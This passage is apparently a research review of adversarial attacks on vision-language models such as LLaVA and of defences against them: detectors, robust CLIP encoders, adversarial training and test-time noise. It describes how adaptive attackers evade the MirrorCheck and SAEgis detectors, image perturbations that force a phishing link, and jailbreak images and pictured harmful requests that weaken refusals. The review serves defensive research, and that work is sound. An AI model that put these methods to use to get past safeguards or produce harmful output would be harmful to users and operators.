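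The papers that introduced SAEgis, PIP, HiddenDetect and Detect and Suppress report no test against an attacker who knows the detector and tries to evade it. Fares and colleagues did run such a test on their detector, MirrorCheck. It chooses its image generator and encoders at random and slightly changes the encoders' weights each time, so that an attacker cannot prepare for one fixed version. The simulated attacker knew the whole system and optimised over its random choices. Because gradients cannot pass through a written description, they also trained a small network to connect the model that writes the description directly to the image generator.

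With at least seven encoders, MirrorCheck still classified more than 98% of images correctly, though this test used only 10 pairs of original and target images. In a second test, with one to five encoders, accuracy ranged from 50% to 85% when the attacker knew all the encoders. With a single encoder it was 50% or 55%, no better than guessing whether an image was clean or attacked. The accuracy figures in the second test are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 images per test. Fares and colleagues describe accuracy as high when the attacker knows all the encoders, which is hard to defend for the smaller sets of encoders.

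The adaptive images used to evade MirrorCheck were less successful at producing the attacker's chosen description. This is expected because MirrorCheck checks the description itself. The model must describe something that is not in the image, and a picture of that thing must still resemble the original image.

SAEgis does not create the same conflict for the attacker, because making the model call a dog a panda does not require those 256 features to be active. Its most reliable signal seems to be fine texture in the first encoder layer, which attackers can reduce, as UltraBreak already does to improve transfer. Smoother perturbations might therefore evade SAEgis even if the attacker does not know about it.

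## Making the encoder robust

A detector leaves the encoder as fragile as before, so an attacker who gets past it faces no further obstacle. Developers can instead train the encoder so that small perturbations hardly change its output. This has made open models much harder to mislead, but they describe ordinary pictures somewhat less well.

### Training against an attacker

The usual method is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues described as a min-max problem in their 2017 paper on projected gradient descent. With θ for the network's weights, x for an image, y for the correct answer and L for the loss, training looks for

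min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ], within the budget ε

The attacker's inner problem is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the developer's outer problem is to change the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. In practice, the training program runs a short attack on each image before it updates the weights. A ten-step attack makes each update take roughly eleven times as much computation.

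A network trained this way gains nothing from a pattern that an attacker can reverse within the budget. It has to rely on what Ilyas and colleagues call robustly useful features. Its accuracy on unaltered images usually falls because it gives up other features that would have helped with them.

### Replacing only the encoder

LLaVA-1.5 uses the published CLIP encoder unchanged, so a developer can fine-tune a copy of CLIP to be robust and replace the original with it, without changing the projector or language model. This takes little compute, but it works only if the projector can still use the vectors that the new encoder produces.

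TeCoA, an early method by Mao and colleagues, trains CLIP as a classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Let f be the image encoder, g the text encoder and tₖ a short caption naming class k. For an image of class y, the loss is

max over δ of −log( exp(cos(f(x + δ), g(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(x + δ), g(tₖ))) )

TeCoA trains the encoder to match a perturbed photograph to the caption for its own class better than to the others. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two problems. The loss covers only ImageNet's classes, so the encoder can lose its ability to distinguish other classes. On a test of car models, TeCoA lowered CLIP's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 77.9% to 37.9%. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector, so training can change lengths arbitrarily, and LLaVA's projector is sensitive to them.

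Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or captions. It keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder, f₀, and minimises

max over δ of ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖²

The new encoder should give a perturbed image the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one. Since δ can also be zero, the same loss keeps the embeddings of clean images in place. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this preserves CLIP's comparisons with any text t:

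| cos(f(x), g(t)) − cos(f₀(x), g(t)) | ≤ 2 ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / ‖f₀(x)‖

If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away, its cosine similarity with any other vector changes by at most 0.1. The proof applies to CLIP's image embedding, but LLaVA receives the patch vectors, so only experiments can show whether LLaVA keeps working. FARE needs only two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

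Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, object that distances between vectors with many entries tend to be nearly uniform, which makes squared distance a poor measure of similar meaning. They use cosine similarity instead. With c = f(x) for the clean image and p = f(x + δ) for the perturbed one, Sim-CLIP minimises

−½ [ cos(p, sg(c)) + cos(c, sg(p)) ]

Here sg means that training treats the vector as a constant and does not adjust the weights through it. This is meant to keep the encoder from mapping every image to the same vector, which would make the two embeddings match perfectly but carry no information.

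Sim-CLIP's training loss compares the encoder's outputs only with each other, so it does not explicitly keep the encoder close to the original CLIP. The encoder presumably stays close because it starts as the original CLIP and trains for only two passes over the data. Like TeCoA, Sim-CLIP also does not constrain the lengths of the output vectors.

### Scoring captions under attack

Most of these experiments measure how well a model captions an attacked image, using a score called CIDEr that Vedantam and colleagues introduced in 2015. It compares the model's caption c with m captions written by people, s₁ … sₘ. For phrases of n words, let gₙ be a vector with one entry per phrase. The entry is larger if the phrase is frequent in the caption and smaller if it appears in the captions of many other images, so "fire engine" counts for much more than "of a". The score for that phrase length is

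(1/m) Σⱼ cos( gₙ(c), gₙ(sⱼ) )

CIDEr averages this over phrases of one to four words and multiplies by a constant, so the result is not a percentage. LLaVA scores well over 100 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, while a caption that shares no phrases with the human ones scores 0. A correct caption in unusual words also scores badly, so a 28-point gain does not mean that 28% more captions are right.

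Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining anything else. They attacked the model with full access to its weights, trying to make its answers as wrong as possible. The table gives CIDEr on COCO and accuracy in per cent on VQA-v2. The training budget follows each encoder's name.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
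|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

FARE's main advantage is on clean images. Under attack, all four robust encoders still lose more than half of their score.

Robust encoders did much better against output hijacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six fixed texts, including a phishing link, using 25 images for each text. With the original CLIP, every attempt succeeded, even at the smaller perturbation budget of 2/255. With encoders trained at 4/255, no attempt succeeded at either budget. Making a model with a robust encoder produce one exact text is evidently harder than making its caption wrong in some way.

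Whether Sim-CLIP improves on FARE is unclear. Under a 4/255 attack on COCO, Hossain and Imteaj report 90.3 for Sim-CLIP and 83.5 for FARE, both trained at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 40.9 for FARE on the same model at the same attack budget, so Hossain and Imteaj probably used a much weaker attack. When Malik and colleagues retrained both encoders at LLaVA's resolution and attacked them strongly at 8/255, FARE did slightly better on average.

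### Letting go of CLIP's embeddings

CLIP's original embeddings are hard for a robust encoder to reproduce because they partly reflect faint patterns that an attacker can change. FARE trains the new encoder to reproduce these embeddings from pixels in which those patterns are no longer reliable. No encoder can do this perfectly, so the result is a compromise. An encoder trained to be robust from the start can base its embeddings on properties that survive a perturbation, but an existing projector cannot use those embeddings.

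In June 2026, Malik and colleagues tested this alternative. Their main encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as LLaVA's CLIP encoder. Like CLIP, it was trained on image–text pairs from the web, but with adversarial perturbations throughout. They then trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with it.

To limit the compute needed to choose among candidate encoders, researchers first fitted a linear map from each encoder's vectors to CLIP's and measured how well attacked images could be classified from the mapped vectors. Encoders with adversarial image–text pretraining did far better than those trained only on ImageNet classification. The researchers then trained complete LLaVA models with selected encoders and found broadly the same pattern.

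The paper's strongest attack computes perturbations against several correct captions or answers, sets aside the images that already fail, and attacks the rest again at higher numerical precision. On COCO at 8/255, FARE scored 48.6 under a simple attack but only 17.9 under this one. The next table gives results for this attack at 8/255, twice the budget used in training. Caption scores are averages over two datasets, and question-answering scores are averages over four.

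| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE under attack by 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points, and also does better on clean images. Retraining LLaVA does not explain the gap. In a separate experiment, Malik and colleagues fully fine-tuned LLaVA with each encoder, and the FARE version still scored 18.0 on COCO under the strong attack, compared with 47.1 for AdvXL-G.

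They conclude that requiring an encoder to stay close to CLIP limits how robust it can be. That is plausible, but the experiment changes two things at once. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained without that requirement, but it also had far more adversarial training than FARE's two passes over ImageNet. The ImageNet classifier was also trained without the requirement, and it did worse than FARE. Training an encoder with FARE's objective on the same web data as AdvXLCLIP-L would show how much the requirement itself reduces robustness.

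A similar problem affects their claim that image–text pretraining matters more than scale. The ImageNet classifier is smaller and was trained on much less data, so its results don't show how a large encoder trained without text would perform. AdvXL-G's results give the claim some indirect support. That model had image–text pretraining followed by adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, and it did worse than AdvXLCLIP-L, which skipped the ImageNet stage.

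Another group's results support the general approach. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) also pretrained a CLIP-type encoder adversarially from scratch and then used adversarial images in instruction tuning. They report robustness gains of about 30% in captioning and 20% in question answering over earlier methods.

### Adversarial training of the whole model

Malik and colleagues also applied adversarial training to LLaVA itself. During instruction tuning, a three-step attack perturbed each image by at most 4/255 to make the correct answer less probable. The projector and language model learned to give the correct answer despite the perturbation, while the encoder stayed fixed.

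| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 54.8 | 0.0 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

With the original CLIP, this nearly halved the caption score on clean images and gave no protection against the strong attack. One likely reason is that the fragile encoder maps a perturbed image of a dog to vectors that represent something else. Learning to answer "dog" from those vectors may teach the language model to ignore the image.

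With AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning raised performance under attack by 1.9 CIDEr points in captioning and 4.3 percentage points in question answering. It lowered performance on clean images by 4.0 and 2.4 points, respectively. The captioning loss outweighs the gain unless attacks are common. The tuning may be worthwhile for question answering, since accuracy under attack rose on all four datasets.

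Malik and colleagues call robust visual representations a strict prerequisite for adversarial training of a multimodal model. Their results support this for a frozen encoder. They report no run in which the original CLIP encoder was also trained, so they don't show whether adversarial training could make it robust.

When the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder was updated during adversarial tuning, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. Developers such as the Qwen team keep training their encoder together with the language model, so starting from a robust encoder may not be enough if later training reduces its robustness.

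### What clean images lose

The loss of accuracy on clean images varies by task, which the averages do not show. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, LLaVA's clean accuracy was 42.9% with the original CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0% with FARE and 22.6% with AdvXL-G. A small perturbation can disturb the fine strokes of letters, so a robust encoder may learn to rely on them less. For a model that reads forms or screens, the lost accuracy could outweigh the added robustness.

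Robust encoders also made LLaVA report more objects that were not in the picture. On POPE, the mean F1 score fell from 86.4 with the original CLIP to 77.1 with FARE and 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L. Adversarial tuning raised the AdvXLCLIP-L score to 84.8.

A larger encoder can recover some of the clean performance lost in making the encoder robust. AdvXLCLIP-H averaged 100.0 on clean captions, almost matching the original CLIP, and 44.2 under the strong attack.

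Making an encoder resistant to attack does not also make it resistant to ordinary image corruptions such as fog. Malik and colleagues measured how much COCO scores fell between the mildest and most severe versions of 15 such corruptions. The original CLIP lost less than AdvXLCLIP-L on ten of them. In simulated fog, CLIP's score fell by 14% and AdvXLCLIP-L's by 61%. With reduced contrast, the losses were 31% and 95%. An encoder that has learned to ignore faint differences may have too little information to work with when fog or low contrast makes the whole image faint.

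### Jailbreak images

Malik and colleagues also ran Qi and colleagues' jailbreak attack on each model, with full access to its weights. They paired the resulting images with about 1,200 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and counted the answers that a classifier rated as toxic.

| Encoder and training | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
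| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

AdvXLCLIP-L reduced the number of toxic answers by 62% at the smallest budget and by about half at the others. None of the models was trained against jailbreaks. FARE gave similar protection at 16/255, but at 128/255 it did worse than the original CLIP.

The counts have two weaknesses. They include no figure for an unaltered image, so it is unclear how many of the 217 toxic answers the attack caused. The original CLIP also produced fewer toxic answers at 64/255 than at 16/255, although the larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does. The attack evidently did not find the most effective images, and a better attack might raise the other counts too.

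Schlarmann and colleagues included the missing baseline in a smaller test with 40 harmful requests. With the original CLIP, LLaVA gave 12 harmful answers without an attack, 24 with a perturbation of 16/255 and 36 with one of 64/255. With FARE, the counts were 13, 15 and 23. At 16/255, FARE therefore prevented most of the additional harmful answers caused by the attack, but it did not reduce the number LLaVA gave without one. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it may overstate robustness.

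### Does the weakness lie mainly in the encoder?

Malik and colleagues claim that adversarial vulnerability "propagates primarily through the visual encoder". In one sense this has to be true, because an attacker's pixels can only enter a LLaVA-type model through the encoder. The more interesting claim is that an attack's success depends much more on the encoder's instability than on the language model's reaction.

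Their transfer tests support this for misperception attacks. The tests used several LLaVA models with the same language model but different encoders. With perturbations of up to 8/255, images computed on the model with the original CLIP encoder reduced its COCO score to 2.0, but models with FARE or AdvXL encoders still scored at least 108, so sharing a language model hardly helped the attack transfer.

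Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether adversarial images transfer between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open models that use the same CLIP encoder with different language models. Images computed on OpenFlamingo with a perturbation limit of 4/255 reduced LLaVA's COCO score from 115.5 to 25.5. The same images had no clear effect when LLaVA used a FARE encoder instead.

LLaVA's COCO score under a simple attack at 8/255 was 75.6 with AdvXL-G as its only encoder, but 10.9 when it also received vectors from the original CLIP. The language model did not learn to rely on the robust vectors over the fragile ones, so adding a robust encoder beside a weak one gives almost no protection.

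The language of the request makes little difference either. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, computed perturbations with text in one of 12 languages and found that they also spoiled answers in the others. One would expect this if the damage is already in the image vectors.

The case for making the encoder robust is much weaker for jailbreaks, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that sharing an encoder did not make jailbreak images transfer between models, and because even a blank image can weaken refusals. A robust encoder limits an attacker's control over the image vectors, but which vectors lead to compliance still depends on the language model.

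### Random changes at test time

An operator who cannot retrain a model can add random noise to each image before encoding it. Malik and colleagues tried this on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. Performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, while performance on clean images fell only a little.

Noise helps even though random changes mostly cancel out in a weighted sum of pixels. This suggests that these perturbations depend on exact pixel values, as Lin and colleagues found for jailbreak images. Consistent with this, the average cosine similarity between the vectors after the projector for an attacked image and its clean original rose from 0.53 without noise to 0.71 with it. With the adversarially tuned AdvXLCLIP-L model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise and stayed there at every noise level.

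How well this protects a model depends on what the attacker knows. One who expects the noise can prepare for it by maximising the average loss over many noisy copies:

max over δ of E over η of L(x + δ + η), where η is random noise

Malik and colleagues report that noise still helped substantially against this attacker, but that it does not protect against a fully adaptive attacker with white-box access. They recommend noise only where the attacker does not know how the operator processes images.

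Changing the text helps much less. When the encoder was fragile, warning the model that the image might be perturbed or putting a random sentence before the question helped only slightly against the strong attack.

### Using known features in training

Adversarial training improves robustness without identifying which features the encoder should keep. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) presents SAE-FT, a method that fine-tunes CLIP to classify images while limiting how much it changes the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) found in the original encoder.

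Let r₀ and r be an image's embeddings before and after fine-tuning, s₀ and s the corresponding SAE feature activations, and W the matrix that turns features back into an embedding. One penalty discourages changes that the SAE's features cannot express:

‖ (r − r₀) − W(s − s₀) ‖²

Another adds up the activations of features that were inactive for that image in the original CLIP. The SAE always keeps 16 of its 2,048 features active, so a new feature can appear only if an old one disappears. Fine-tuning therefore mostly changes the strength of the existing features. In one example, CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, and SAE-FT corrected this by strengthening the "pirate ship" feature while keeping the "schooner" feature.

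The paper's title refers to robustness to distribution shift, where test images differ from the training images for ordinary reasons. Morelli and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches, artistic renderings, naturally difficult photographs and a newly collected test set. They also ran tests on wildlife camera and satellite images. None of the images contained adversarial perturbations.

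On the four ImageNet variants, SAE-FT averaged 64.6%, compared with 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. A plain penalty on ‖r − r₀‖², which uses no SAE, reached 64.5%. SAE-FT did keep more of the original features (78% overlap against 67%) and scored higher on the wildlife pictures. The results also depended on the SAE's settings. Allowing 32 active features instead of 16 lowered accuracy on artistic renderings from 78.5% to 72.0%, although the researchers did not retune the penalties for this change.

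The plain penalty is essentially FARE's objective without the adversarial perturbations. One could therefore test whether knowledge of features helps against attacks by applying SAE-FT's penalties to perturbed images, so that training discourages any feature that a perturbation switches on. If that did no better than FARE at the same budget, the SAE would help explain the training but add little protection.

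### Attacks that a robust encoder leaves open

Adversarial training here prepares an encoder for limited changes to every pixel. Beyond that limit, protection declines and can disappear. FARE, trained with a limit of 4/255, resisted most attempts to force a chosen caption at that level, but most attempts succeeded at 8/255 in tests by Malik and colleagues. AdvXLCLIP-L resisted them at 8/255, but its ordinary captions still lost more than half of their score. Jailbreakers who upload their own images don't have to keep their changes within any limit. A visible patch on a web page also differs from the training conditions, because it changes some pixels greatly and leaves the rest alone.

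Robust training has no error to remove when the encoder correctly reads an image's harmful meaning. A poor encoder can even make a model seem safer than it is. In a multilingual study, Malik and colleagues wrote harmful requests into pictures in 12 languages. Two models that had learned most of their languages late, during instruction tuning, reliably read and followed the English text. They gave fewer harmful answers in other scripts, mostly because they failed to read the request, and did not refuse more often.

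A better encoder would remove that accidental protection. Qwen3-VL, whose training included many languages at every stage, could read more of the requests and actively refused many of them.
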